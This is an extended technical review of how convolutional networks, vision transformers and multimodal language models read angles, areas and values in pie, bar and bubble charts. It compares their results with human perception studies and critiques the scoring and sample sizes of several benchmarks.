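Haehn, Tompkin and Pfister (2018), in *Evaluating ‘Graphical Perception’ with CNNs*, tested convolutional neural networks, which process images but not language, on these tasks before anyone tested language models. They trained each network on 60,000 images per task and tested it on new images of the same kind. Across the networks, the typical error was 9.7 percentage points on pie charts and 4.4 on bar charts. The most accurate network missed by 2.3 points on pie charts and 2.1 on bar charts, and the difference was not significant.

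Haehn and colleagues also tested bare marks, and the networks ranked the encodings differently from people. Angle ranked seventh, eighth or ninth of nine encodings for all six networks they compared. Area ranked first or second for four of them, although people judge areas less accurately than angles.

*Evaluating Graphical Perception with Multimodal LLMs* repeats these tests with language models, using the same image generator. The researchers tested each model three times on the same 55 images per task. Most prompts included no examples, but the researchers also tested versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision that they had trained further on 5,000 images. In some comparisons, the models made larger errors on pies than on bars. The researchers also concluded that models beat people on some tasks.

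That second conclusion seems to rest on a mismatch of units. People in the 1984 experiment answered in percentages, so judging a true value of 75 as 70 was an error of 5. The prompts for the models set the largest value to 1.0, and the models had to give the other four as decimals. The same misjudgement would then be 0.7 instead of 0.75, an error of 0.05.

Judging by the study's prompts, formula and error sizes, the models' scores are very likely in fractions and the human scores in percentage points. The formula has no step that multiplies the answers by 100, and the average errors for models are numbers like 0.06. These can't be percentage points, because the prompt asked for one decimal place, and rounding to the nearest tenth alone causes an average error of 2.5 points.

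The effect on the scores is large, as the table below shows. Haehn and colleagues calculated the table's value for random guessing on this task, a log score of 4.7.

| Answers | Miss in percentage points | Score from percentage points | Score from fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on bars, 1984 | 1.9 | 1.04 | −2.80 |
| People on pies, 1984 | 3.9 | 2.01 | −2.61 |
| A model that misses by 0.06 | 6 | 2.61 | −2.43 |
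| Random guessing | 26 | 4.70 | −1.38 |

A model score of −2.43 looks far superior to the human 1.04. On a single scale, the same model does worse than people on both bars and pies. On the fraction scale even random guessing would beat people, because no answer between 0 and 1 can score above 0.17. (The 2.61 is an upper limit for the model. It treats every miss as exactly 6 points, and a mixture of small and large misses with the same average would score somewhat lower.)

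Under this rule, a model can score worse than people only by answering outside the range. The study's supplement mentions a few answers between 1 and 40 and one of 83. A model that answered "83" may well have meant 83%, the unit the human participants used, and in that case its answer would have been scored as a very large error.

Rescoring would not make the comparison fair either, because the answer format limits how well a model can do. A perfect reader who rounded every ratio to the nearest tenth would score about 1.05 in percentage points, almost exactly what people scored on bars. The untrained models favoured round values, with many answers at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

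The comparison of pies with bars is less affected, because both sets of model scores use the same units, but measuring errors in fractions still shrinks the difference between them. If a model misses by 5 percentage points on bars and 10 on pies, its scores in percentage points are 2.36 and 3.34, a difference of nearly one unit. In fractions they are −2.51 and −2.15, a difference of 0.36, because the 1/8 added to each error is then equivalent to 12.5 percentage points. A real disadvantage for pies could therefore easily be mistaken for equal performance.

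Some of the pie errors may also come from listing slices in the wrong order rather than misjudging angles. The model had to list the slices counterclockwise from the largest, so if it read them all correctly but went clockwise, most of its answers would count as wrong. A similar error is possible with bars, because the list runs right from the largest bar and then has to continue from the left edge, and the prompt doesn't include this step.

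The same study also asked for the size of single marks, but the units again make it hard to compare area with length. The prompts asked for a length between 0 and 100, an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, and a circle's area between 3.14 and 5,026.55 square units. If the researchers put those numbers straight into the formula, a model that overestimated everything by 10% would score 2.36 on a line of 50 units and 7.97 on a circle of 2,500. Area would look much harder even though the relative error is the same.

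One answer does suggest that the models have trouble with area. It exceeded 60,000, about six times the area of the whole image, although the models were told to assume that the circle fits into an image of 100 by 100 pixels. They may have assumed a different image size, which would distort an area estimate far more than a length estimate because area grows with the square of length.

### Reading a value with an axis or a legend

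Charts normally have an axis or a legend to help with reading values. In *EncQA*, Mukherjee, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on simple charts of this kind. They built the test because they suspected that the usual benchmarks barely measure whether a model can read a mark by eye. They checked all 1,250 human-written test questions in ChartQA, then the most widely used benchmark for chart questions, and found that a model could answer 81% of them from text printed on the chart, without judging a bar or a slice. GPT-4o's score of 85.7% on ChartQA therefore doesn't show how well it judges sizes.

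The charts in EncQA show the same sort of data as dots along an axis, as bars, or as circles and squares of different areas. To test value retrieval, Mukherjee and colleagues asked 50 questions for each of the three encodings, such as "What is the value of Var at C?", and accepted any number within 5% of the true value. They also asked 100 questions for each encoding about which mark was the largest or smallest.

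| Question | Encoding | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 | Phi-3.5 Vision | InternVL2-26B | Molmo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the value | Position | 54% | 48% | 72% | 48% | 60% |
| | Length | 38% | 34% | 64% | 72% | 64% |
| | Area | 20% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Find the largest or smallest | Position | 93% | 97% | 93% | 83% | 98% |
| | Length | 99% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| | Area | 96% | 98% | 88% | 85% | 97% |

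All five models in the table did worst with area when they had to state a value. The last three, which are open models that anyone can download, clearly beat the two OpenAI models on bars, but their performance fell much further with area. For GPT-4o and o1, position, length and area come in the same order that Cleveland and McGill proposed for people.

However, the charts differ in more than the encoding. A reader can follow a straight line from a bar or dot to a tick mark on a numbered axis. Circles have no axis, so the reader has to find the two sample circles in a legend that the target falls between and estimate how far between them it lies. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the gap to this extra step, noting that colour shading, the other encoding that needed a legend, was just as difficult (16% for both GPT-4o and o1). But shading is also at the bottom of the human ranking, so this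 result doesn't show whether the legend or the encoding causes the difficulty. Telling them apart would require a test using bars with a legend instead of an axis.

The models could detect differences in area when asked for the largest or smallest mark. GPT-4o and o1 found the extreme circle or square at least 96% of the time, even though the largest of five circles would typically have been only about 6% bigger than the next one if the areas were proportional to the values. The models even did better with area than with length when they had to say which of two charts had the larger marks on average. GPT-4o and the three open models answered all of these questions correctly with areas, compared with 78% to 98% with bars. As with people, the ranking of the encodings depends on the question.

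How EncQA generates its data makes the retrieval scores look even worse. Mukherjee and colleagues drew the values from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so most lie between 45 and 55. Always answering "50" without looking at the chart would be within 5% of the truth about 38% of the time. GPT-4o and o1 did about that well on bars and much worse on areas. For questions about the average of all the marks in a chart, always answering "50" would be right about 74% of the time if the chart has five marks, while GPT-4o got 40% with bars and 16% with areas.

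A model that scores below a constant guess extracts some information from the picture but converts it into the wrong number. Small random errors around the true size would have kept its answers near 50 as well. The low scores are consistent with a model that matches a circle to the wrong legend entry or assumes its own scale. Either mistake would make the number wrong but still let the model pick the largest circle.

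Longer thinking did not help with this. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, used between 400 and 8,590 tokens (pieces of words) per question but still did slightly worse than GPT-4o on all three retrieval tasks. Bigger models were not reliably better either. These models are from 2024, however, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do with a legend.

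### Bare shapes and GPT-5.5

Yang and Chen removed the legend and the axis. For each trial, they started a new conversation and showed GPT-5.5 an image of one shape, such as a circle in the middle of a white square, and the model gave it a number. They then showed it a second image with a shape of the same kind, and it gave that a number on the same scale. The shapes represented values from 1 to 100, leaving out the smallest because tiny shapes cause large errors. Each encoding had 48 trials.

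For lengths, circles, squares and angles, the exponents were between 0.985 and 1.001. With an exponent of 0.985, a circle four times as large gets a number 3.9 times as large. For people, most estimates of that ratio lie between 2.6 and 3.3. The method can detect distortion in a model, because the same procedure gave an exponent of about 0.88 for brightness and negative exponents for colour scales. GPT-5.5 seems to have read some colours by their hue angle or grey level, which runs opposite to the scale.

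The exponent measures bias, not scatter. If each of GPT-5.5's ratios were randomly off by 10%, the fitted exponent would still be within about 0.02 of the true one, because the ratios in the experiment span a wide range. Differences among exponents between 0.985 and 1.001 are therefore too small to rank the encodings. The log errors do rank them, with length lowest, followed by the two kinds of area, then angle, then the slope of a line.

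These errors are hard to compare with human errors. In half of the trials the second shape was larger than the first, so the true answer was over 100%, which never happens in Cleveland and McGill's experiments. If the first shape stands for 5 and the second for 95, the true ratio is 1,900%, and an answer 2% too high misses by 38 points and scores 5.3. With the shapes in the opposite order, an answer 2% too high misses by 0.1 points and scores −2.1. The average score therefore depends heavily on which pairs the researchers chose. They used the same types of pair for every encoding, so the ranking of the encodings is more trustworthy than the average scores themselves.

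GPT-5.5 probably worked from the images alone, without tools to measure them. Yang and Chen list four settings: the exact model version, low reasoning effort, short answers, and images at their original resolution. None of these is a tool, and a model used through OpenAI's API can run code on an image only if the programmer turns that on.

The model could still have calculated the areas. The prompt invited it to explain its reasoning briefly before answering, so it could have estimated a circle's radius and applied the area formula. Teghtsoonian's participants reached an exponent close to 1 in much the same way. If so, the good result for area reflects how well the model judges length. This would also explain why area came second. Errors for area should be about twice as large as for length, because misjudging a radius by 2% changes the calculated area by about 4%. Yang and Chen don't report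 what the explanations contained, but reading them would be a simple way to test this idea.

The scoring for angles was lenient. Two lines that meet at a point form two angles that add up to 360 degrees, and a small arc in the image marked the one the model had to judge. Yang and Chen subtracted the model's answer from 360 if that brought it closer to the correct value, so an answer of 60 degrees for an angle of 300 became 300. They don't say how often they did this, but at least one of the two marked angles was larger than 180 degrees in 36 of the 48 trials, so they could have done it often.

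Other models make this mistake often enough for the rule to matter. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026), five models ranked angles by size and placed between 3% and 32% of the very narrow and very wide ones closer to where the angle on the wrong side would rank. The leniency has precedent, since Skau and Kosara made a similar correction for people who had judged the wrong part of a chart. But under this rule, GPT-5.5's exponent for angle describes only how well it measures an angle once the correct side has been chosen for it. On a pie chart, reading the wrong side of a 70% slice gives an answer of 30%.

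Even with this help, the model judged angle less accurately than area. Cleveland and McGill found the opposite order in 1986 for people judging bare shapes. Two other results give the model's order some support. Angles were among the hardest marks for the networks that Haehn and colleagues trained, and in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Claude Opus 4.7 ordered 88.5% of angle pairs correctly, compared with 96.8% of size pairs. These are very different systems and tasks, so the agreement is suggestive at most. Yang and Chen tested one model with 48 trials per encoding and call their work a pilot study.

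Their angles were also simpler than those in a pie chart. One of the two lines always pointed horizontally to the right, so the model only needed to judge the direction of the other. Lee and colleagues found that people also judge the direction of tilted lines surprisingly well. A pie slice can start anywhere, has neighbours on both sides, and often has a label that the model must first match to the right slice.

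## How well do models read whole pie charts and bubble charts?

The results for pies conflict. In one large comparison, GPT-4o answered fewer questions correctly about pies than about bars. In another, GPT-4o and a Gemini model read pies better than any other type of chart. Models scored low on bubble charts in 2025, but the questions didn't test the reading of area on its own. By mid-2026 the best models scored around 90% on some standard chart tests and below 50% on a test built from professional charts, but we can't infer much about pies from either result.

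### Pies with the numbers printed on them

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models*, drew each of 1,000 small tables as 14 types of chart, so that differences in score would come from the chart and not the data. Each table had at most five values. GPT-4o wrote questions for ten tasks, such as stating a value, finding the largest one or putting all the values in order, which gave each model 140,000 combinations of chart and question. GPT-4o also graded the answers against the original tables, and when the researchers checked a sample by hand, 99% of its grades were right.

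With the numbers printed on the charts, GPT-4o correctly answered 85.0% of the questions about bar charts and 69.1% of those about pie charts. Misjudged angles probably don't explain this gap, because the model could read the values as text.

GPT-4o's scores on the separate tasks suggest a different problem, which is matching numbers to categories. On pies it scored 93% at giving the range of the values, which requires only the smallest and largest numbers. It scored 46.3% at putting all the categories in order, which requires matching every number to its category. A model that matched each of five categories correctly about 86% of the time would get all five right about 46% of the time. Mismatches are easier to make on a pie because slices are often identified by a colour legend, while a bar's name is normally directly under it.

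The comparison also puts pies at a disadvantage. Some of the tables held values by year, which few designers would put in a pie, and the ten tasks include finding a correlation, which pies are poorly suited to show. GPT-4o's 69.1% therefore partly reflects the use of pies for unsuitable data and tasks.

### Taking the numbers away

Zhang and colleagues also removed the printed numbers from three kinds of chart. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 30 points on each.

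| Chart | Numbers printed | No numbers | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 85.0% | 53.4% | 31.6 |
| Line | 72.6% | 42.8% | 29.8 |
| Scatter plot | 75.1% | 41.2% | 33.9 |

Two open models, InternVL2 and the much smaller Phi-3.5 Vision, started with lower scores and lost between 12 and 20 points. The comparison does not include pie charts, but models would probably lose at least as much on pie chart questions that ask for a value, because a pie has no axis.

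The researchers then broke charts down further, into versions that show the value with a single encoding or an unusual combination of encodings. They gave the models written guidance on how to read the unfamiliar versions.

| What shows the value | GPT-4o | InternVL2 | Phi-3.5 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 17.6% | 18.3% | 17.8% |
| Colour alone | 21.1% | 20.7% | 18.9% |
| Area alone | 22.6% | 21.1% | 19.6% |
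| Position alone | 41.2% | 33.4% | 27.9% |
| Position and length | 22.9% | 25.2% | 21.2% |
| Position and area | 24.4% | 24.1% | 20.9% |
| Position, length and area (an ordinary bar) | 53.4% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

In the first four rows, position ranks highest, as in Cleveland and McGill's ranking, but the rest of the order differs because all three models did slightly better with area than with length. The lower scores may also be close to what a model can get without reading the chart. On length, the three models scored within one point of each other, although they scored 85.0%, 57.6% and 52.2% on bars with printed numbers. Some of the tasks, such as deciding whether two attributes are correlated, have few plausible answers, which makes guessing easier.

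The combinations in the lower rows are the best evidence that familiarity matters. Adding length to a chart that already shows the value by position removes no information, and a reader could ignore it, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 41.2% to 22.9%. The two best scores were for position alone, which makes an ordinary scatter plot, and for position, length and area together, which make an ordinary bar chart. These are surely the two designs most common in the models' training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned common chart patterns rather than the visual elements that make them up. We can therefore learn little from these scores about whether a model can judge length or area as such.

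The researchers also tested which parts of a chart a model's answer depends on. They divided images of bar charts into 144 regions and blanked out one at a time, counting a region as important if blanking it changed the model's confidence in its answer a lot. They then compared the important regions with those a person had marked as necessary, such as the top of the right bar and the nearby part of the axis.

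InternVL2 relied on the right regions in 86 of 100 bar charts without printed values, but gave a wrong value in 34 of those 86. Phi-3.5 Vision relied on the right regions in 80 charts and gave a wrong value in 51 of them. When the values were printed, InternVL2 relied on the right regions in 92 charts and gave a wrong value in 13 of them. On one unlabelled chart, both models used the right region but answered 9,000 when the correct value was 10,337.4.

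So these two models often located a bar and then misread its height against the axis. The researchers did not run the analysis on GPT-4o, because it requires many model calls. They also did not run it on pies, which have no axis to misread, so a model might fail on them in a different way.

### Shares read from unlabelled pies

The most direct test of how well models read pie charts comes from He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*. They collected 3,600 charts without data labels, including 700 pies, and had models recover each chart's values. The prompt included the chart's data table with the headings intact and the numbers blanked out, so the model only had to fill in the numbers.

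Their error measure divides each miss by the largest value in the chart. If the largest slice of a pie is 40% and a model gives 34% for a 30% slice, the 4-point miss counts as a 10% error. A table that the scoring program could not read counts as a 100% error.

| Model | Error on pies | Error on bar charts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.6% | 10.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 9.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.4% | 13.9% |
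| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.6% | 13.7% |

Which chart types are hardest to read varies by model. GPT-4.1's error on pies was less than half its error on bars, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's error was three times as large on pies as on bars. The bar charts were harder in one respect, because they included grouped and stacked bars and averaged 12 values each, compared with 4.4 for the pies. That would make pies easier than bars for every model, so it can't explain why Gemini and GLM-4.5V did so much worse on pies. He and colleagues suggest that the mix of charts in each model's training data may explain the differences.

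If the largest slice in a typical pie here was about 40%, the errors convert roughly to an average miss of a little under 2 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and about 4.5 for GPT-4o. Redmond's online participants missed by 1.8 points on average on two-slice pies. GPT-4.1 may therefore have read shares about as well as people do, although the pies were different, and pies with more slices have more small slices, where large misses are less likely.

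The models became less accurate when a slice took up more than half of the pie. He et al. give examples of this effect but don't report its size. If it shows up in their scores, it is probably larger than it looks, because the scores divide each error by the largest value in the chart. A miss of 6 points counts as 15% in a pie whose largest slice is 40%, but as less than 9% if that slice is 70%. The geometry doesn't explain the difficulty, since a reader who can judge the remaining 30% of a pie can subtract it from 100 to get the 70% slice.

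### Training a small model to read the charts

He and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first stage, the model saw images of a coordinate system containing a single mark and had to state the mark's coordinates. For circular charts, these were the mark's distance from the centre and its angle, and the model also had to give the angle's share of the full circle. The researchers generated 40,000 such images for each coordinate system, two-axis and circular. In the second stage, they trained the model on 50,000 pairs of chart and table until it could write out the whole table.

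Across all chart types, the error fell from 16.0% to 4.9%. The best of the much larger models they tested, GLM-4.5V, had 5.9%.

On pies the benefit of the first stage disappears. The model trained in both stages had an error of 5.7%, while a version trained only on charts and tables had 4.5%, close to GPT-4.1's 4.6%. Most of that difference seems to come from formatting rather than reading. The two-stage model produced unusable tables for 1.4% of the pies, which count as total failures, and the other version produced none. Excluding those failures, and assuming the failed pies had a typical number of slices, the two-stage model's error is about 4.4%. Learning to state the angle of a single mark therefore neither helped nor harmed the reading of slices, though the first stage did help with bars, where the error fell from 10.8% to 5.7%.

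The comparison with larger models also favours the trained one, because its training charts came from the same software pipeline as the synthetic test charts, which make up 2,856 of the 3,600 in the test. The larger models had no such training. Even so, the drop from 14.6% to about 5% on pies is large and shows that a small model's poor reading of pies in 2025 could be improved by training.

### Pies in tests of visualization literacy

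Several groups have given models the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, which was designed for people. It has 53 multiple-choice questions on 12 charts, each of a different type, and people average 65.5%. Its one pie chart shows the market shares of smartphone makers. Because the test is public and its data are real, a model may have seen the questions in training or may already know the facts. A later version keeps the questions and chart types but replaces the data with made-up values.

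Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, tested four models on the regenerated version. They asked each question five times, reordering the answer options each time. Overall, Qwen3-VL scored 86.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 74.7%, Gemini 2.5 73.2% and GPT-5 49.1%. On pie charts, Qwen3-VL scored 66.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 46.7%. The researchers concluded that models struggle with charts made of coloured segments.

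These two percentages rest on very few answers. They match 7 correct answers out of 15 for Claude and 10 out of 15 for Qwen, and 15 is the total that three questions asked in five orders would give. The answers aren't independent, because they repeat the same three questions about the same pie. Even if they were, Claude's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%, and Qwen's from about 42% to 85%. A model that always answered two of the questions correctly and always missed the third would get Qwen's score. Claude's score isn't a multiple of five, so it must have answered at least one question correctly in some orders and wrongly in others.

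The data show that two strong models of 2025 got some questions about one pie wrong, but they can't establish that pies are harder than other charts or that Qwen3-VL reads pies better than Claude Sonnet 4. Duan and colleagues also write that nearly half of Claude's errors came from pies and stacked bars, which the percentages contradict. Claude missed 8 answers on the pie and, if its 72% accuracy on stacked bars is based on 25 answers, another 7 on stacked bars. Together those would be 15 of its 67 errors, or about a fifth.

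Valentim and Dhanoa (2025), in *The Plot Thickens*, found the reverse with GPT-4o and a Gemini model. They expanded the original test to 380 charts by varying the chart type, colours and title, and asked every question 20 times. The models did best on pies, answering 89% of the questions correctly in all 20 attempts, compared with 10% for stacked bars.

That result is less impressive than it looks. The pies all seem to be the original smartphone chart redrawn in ten colour palettes with two kinds of title, so the many trials again cover only a handful of questions. The data were real market shares, and one of the titles, "Samsung Leads, Apple Second in Global Phone Market Share", gives away the order of the two largest slices. Valentim and Dhanoa found that the type of title affected accuracy.

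Memory could help a model more on the original test than on the regenerated one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, gave both versions to 15 models, and most scored lower on the regenerated one. GPT-5.5 fell from 80.1% to 66.2%. Because these scores combine all 12 chart types, they make it plausible that memory helped with the smartphone pie chart but don't show that it did.

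The prompt can matter more than the data. When the researchers had GPT-5.5 describe what it saw and list the values before answering, its score on the regenerated test rose from 66.2% to 88.0%. The largest Qwen3-VL model rose from 51.4% to 78.4%. Differences in pie scores between studies that used different prompts may therefore come from the prompts.

### Bubble charts

In *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests*, Pandey and Ottley (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 Vision every question of the original test ten times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% on the pie chart. The four models scored between 18.6% and 61.4% on the bubble chart, among the lowest scores for any chart type.

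The bubble chart figures are based on more answers than the pie figures. They match 13 and 43 correct answers out of 70, or seven questions asked ten times each. But all 70 answers are about a single chart, and the models ran at a setting that minimizes variation in their answers, so the repetitions add less evidence than 70 different questions would.

A low score on this chart isn't evidence that models misjudge area. A question can be about a bubble's position instead of its area, and even when it is about area, the model has to find the right bubble among its neighbours. The test also has an "Omit" option for anyone who doesn't know the answer, and choosing it counts as a miss. Gemini chose it for 22.5% of all the test's questions, so part of a low score can come from caution. Mukherjee and colleagues' simpler charts, which show the same data as bars or as circles, are better evidence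 about area.

The treemap scores in the same study, by contrast, may overstate how well models judge area. GPT-4o got 100%, Gemini 66.7% and Llama 60.0%, but one of the tasks is to identify a hierarchy, meaning which tiles belong to which group. A model can do this from the labels and layout without comparing any areas.

Lee and colleagues use a bubble chart of the planets to show that a correct answer doesn't prove a model read the chart. If the bubbles were sized correctly by diameter, a model could answer that Jupiter is larger than Mars without looking at them. In their chart, the two planets have swapped sizes. A model that still says Jupiter is larger may have misjudged the bubbles, or it may have read them correctly and trusted what it knew about planets. They built a 48-question test from conflicts of this kind, across many chart types. Most of the models tended to follow the chart,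 as people overwhelmingly did, while a minority tended to answer from prior knowledge.

### Where the strongest models stand

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 15 models, had reached 99.7% on the original literacy test by 2026, and Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 94.9%. Both scores are far above the human average. Gemini missed the equivalent of 0.14 questions out of 53. Even if every miss had been about the pie chart, it would have answered at least 95% of the pie questions correctly, assuming there are three.

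The same arithmetic is inconclusive on the regenerated test, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93.3%. It missed the equivalent of 3.6 questions, so it could have missed all three about the pie. The high score makes it likely that the model reads pies well, but doesn't prove it.

Results on standard chart tests are similar. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models in July 2026 scored 93% on CharXiv, which uses figures from scientific papers, and 86% on ChartMuseum, which uses charts from the web. People score 80.5% on CharXiv and 93% on ChartMuseum, according to *Toward a Machine Bertin* (Keith-Norambuena, 2026). The best models therefore score higher than people on CharXiv and 7 points lower on ChartMuseum. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 47.1% on the CharXiv questions that require reasoning, so the rise took about two years.

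Two of the tests that Garre and colleagues discuss, ChartQA and ParseBench, list pies among their main formats. The best models now score around 90% on ChartQA, but a model can answer most of the questions from the printed text. ParseBench checks whether a model can turn charts in financial and insurance documents into tables. The best score was 65%, with a default tolerance of only 1%. Both scores combine pies with bars and lines.

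Garre and colleagues built *Chartography* because they considered the older tests nearly saturated. It has 100 tasks from people who read charts for a living, such as finding a design wind speed on a contour map or a child's expected height on a growth chart. Three other experts checked each task, and the answer ranges reflect how precisely each chart can be read. The researchers tested 18 models without tools, many at two levels of reasoning effort, with 20 trials per task. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, passed 45.0% of the trials. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 35.9%, Claude Fable 5 34.8% and GPT-5.5 31.0%.

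Scores are this low partly because the researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model had failed it, so 45.0% measures performance on charts selected to be hard, not on professional charts as a whole. Some failures had nothing to do with vision. On an engineering chart, many models extended the curve to handle a flow below the plotted range, when the right procedure was to use the lowest plotted value. The July scores don't cover models released later in the year.

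*Chartography* does not list pie charts or bubble charts among its formats. The closest format it lists is the wind rose, a circular chart whose spokes show how often the wind blows from each direction. In one task, models had to name the three directions with the longest total time of strong wind. A typical wrong answer included the south-west, which had hardly any strong wind, and left out the west. Because the spokes show values as lengths, the task does not test how well models judge angle or area.

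Many of the visual errors resemble those in the bar charts from 2025. Models often picked the correct curve but read it at the wrong height, for example two gridlines too low. More reasoning effort raised the score for 11 of the 12 models tested at two effort levels, by a median of 4.5 points. But when models reasoned longer, they often kept a misread value and worked out its consequences instead of rechecking the chart. GPT-5.5, which had judged single shapes with almost no bias, failed more than two thirds of these trials.

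## Why do models misread angles and areas, and are the causes the same as in people?

Most of the model errors that researchers have traced come from matching the question to the wrong part of the image, or from assigning the wrong number to the right mark. People usually find the right slice or circle but misjudge its size, so the causes overlap only partly.

A model can lose information about an angle or area at several stages. The image resolution may be too low. The model may lose detail when it cuts the image into small squares for processing. It then has to keep track of the correct angle or circle, match it to a legend if there is one, and express its size as a number.

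### What the pixels contain

To test whether the pixels contain the quantity being judged, Haehn and colleagues trained convolutional networks on one task at a time. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image and combines their responses in layers to output a number. It has no built-in knowledge of charts or language, so if it learns to output the size of an angle, the image must contain enough information to determine that size. The networks trained on many thousands of images, each only 100 by 100 pixels, while the 25 people in the comparison judged ten images of each kind after three for practice.

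Poonam, Vázquez and Ropinski (2026), in *Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers*, repeated the tests with vision transformers, networks that many multimodal models use to process images. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from the others. The researchers trained a plain version, a version with added convolution (CvT), and one that works in small windows and gradually covers larger areas (Swin).

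The table converts the log scores into typical errors. For bare angles and areas, 100 points is the full range of sizes in the images. The human figures for pies and bars come from Cleveland and McGill's experiment.

| Reader | Bare angles | Bare areas | Pies | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.6 | 12.3 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Best convolutional network | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Swin | 1.7 | 4.6 to 7.5 | 18 | 18 |
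| CvT | 18 | 25 to 28 | 23 | 26 |
| Plain vision transformer | 11 | 15 to 17 | 45 | 44 |

(The ranges appear because Poonam and colleagues published two slightly different sets of scores.)

The second row shows that the pixels of even a tiny image record an angle or area far more precisely than people judge it. The compression in people's judgements of area must therefore arise in the reader.

Failed training explains the transformers' poor results on pies and bars better than a severe perceptual weakness does. If the true ratios were spread evenly between 10% and 100%, answering 55% every time would give an error of about 17 to 22 points, depending on how one averages the errors. Swin's error was 18 points on both pies and bars. People's errors differed widely across the five arrangements in the stacked-bar experiment, but Swin's scores were almost identical, which would be unlikely if it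 were reading the charts. The plain transformer did worse than random guessing.

The same networks could do much better if they were first trained to recognise photographs. With this training, the typical error of Poonam and colleagues' CvT fell from 18 points to 1.7 on bare angles and from 25 to 1.4 on bare areas. But every network was still off by about 20 points or more on pies and bars. Poonam and colleagues conclude that vision transformers read charts less well than convolutional networks. That may be right, but the errors they report for the best convolutional network on pies and bars match the averages across all of Haehn's networks.

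The skill of these networks is also narrow. Haehn and colleagues found that networks beat people on bare marks only if the networks had trained on similar images. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of CNNs on Relational Reasoning with Bar Charts*, altered standard bar charts step by step and also found that networks outperformed people only when the training and test images matched. Swin's errors also grew when the width or position of the marks differed from those in its training images. People who have learned to judge bars need no retraining when the bars get wider. So a network can match people's accuracy on familiar images without having learned what people know about length or angle.

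### Cutting the image into patches

The model splits the image into patches, often 14 by 14 pixels each, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A pie 400 pixels across spans about 29 patches, so no single patch shows a whole slice. The model has to combine short pieces of edge from many patches to estimate the slice's share. Splitting the image does not have to lose information, because each list can have as many numbers as the patch has pixel values. But the model may still drop fine detail that did not help it during training.

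Fine detail matters most in small charts. Raising a slice from 25% to 26% turns one of its edges by 3.6 degrees. The outer end of that edge moves 6.3 pixels along the rim if the pie's radius is 100 pixels, but less than one pixel if the radius is 14.

Kanade and Ganu (2025), in *Do You See Me*, tested how small a shape can be before a model misses such changes. They showed Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2024) two squares side by side and asked whether the right one was rotated relative to the left. The squares ranged from half to eight times the width of the model's patches, which they assumed to be 14 pixels. When neither square was rotated, the model always answered correctly. The table gives its accuracy when the right square was rotated. The number in brackets is how many pixels the rotation shifts one end of a side relative to the other.

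| Side of the square | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 pixels | 0% (0.1) | 0% (0.2) | 0% (0.4) | 0% (0.5) |
| 14 pixels | 0% (0.2) | 0% (0.5) | 0% (0.7) | 67% (1.0) |
| 28 pixels | 0% (0.5) | 67% (1.0) | 100% (1.5) | 100% (2.0) |
| 56 pixels | 100% (1.0) | 100% (2.0) | 100% (2.9) | 100% (3.9) |
| 112 pixels | 100% (2.0) | 100% (3.9) | 100% (5.9) | 100% (7.8) |

Kanade and Ganu conclude that the model stops perceiving detail reliably as objects shrink towards the size of a patch. But in the numbers in brackets, the model failed whenever the shift was below about three quarters of a pixel and mostly succeeded once it reached one pixel, whatever the size of the square. The limit may therefore come from the image's pixel grid and have little to do with patches. Showing the same images to models with different patch sizes would distinguish between the two explanations. Each combination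 appears to have had only about three trials, since the accuracies were 0, 67 and 100%.

Training results suggest that splitting images into patches does not put a hard limit on accuracy. Kanade and Ganu gave Qwen2.5-VL 7B about 67,000 practice examples of their tasks. One task is to pick the figure that matches a target from options that differ slightly in size, rotation or proportions. The model's accuracy rose from 50% to 93%, close to the 98% that people achieved. It still cut its images into patches, so the patches must have preserved most of the differences. He and colleagues also trained this small model to read unlabelled pies with much smaller errors.

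Smaller patches didn't reliably help the networks trained from scratch either. With 8-pixel patches, Poonam and colleagues' plain transformer improved on one of five task groups, stacked bars, where its typical error fell from 33 points to 4.3. It did worse on bare marks and no better on pies. Higher-resolution images didn't generally help.

Human eyes also have limited resolution, but that doesn't explain how people misread charts. Macmillan and colleagues' participants underestimated differences between large circles too, and Cai and colleagues found that a donut's size hardly affected accuracy. Losing fine detail would hurt a model on tiny shapes, while people compress size differences between large shapes as well, so similar errors on a small bubble can have different causes.

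### Keeping hold of the right region

A model can register every mark in an image and still answer about the wrong one. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* calls this failure the reference gap, in which the model's words lose their link to a particular object or region as it reasons. The paper's test set, ReGap-Bench, includes 200 scenes of angles and 200 scenes of shapes for the model to rank by size.

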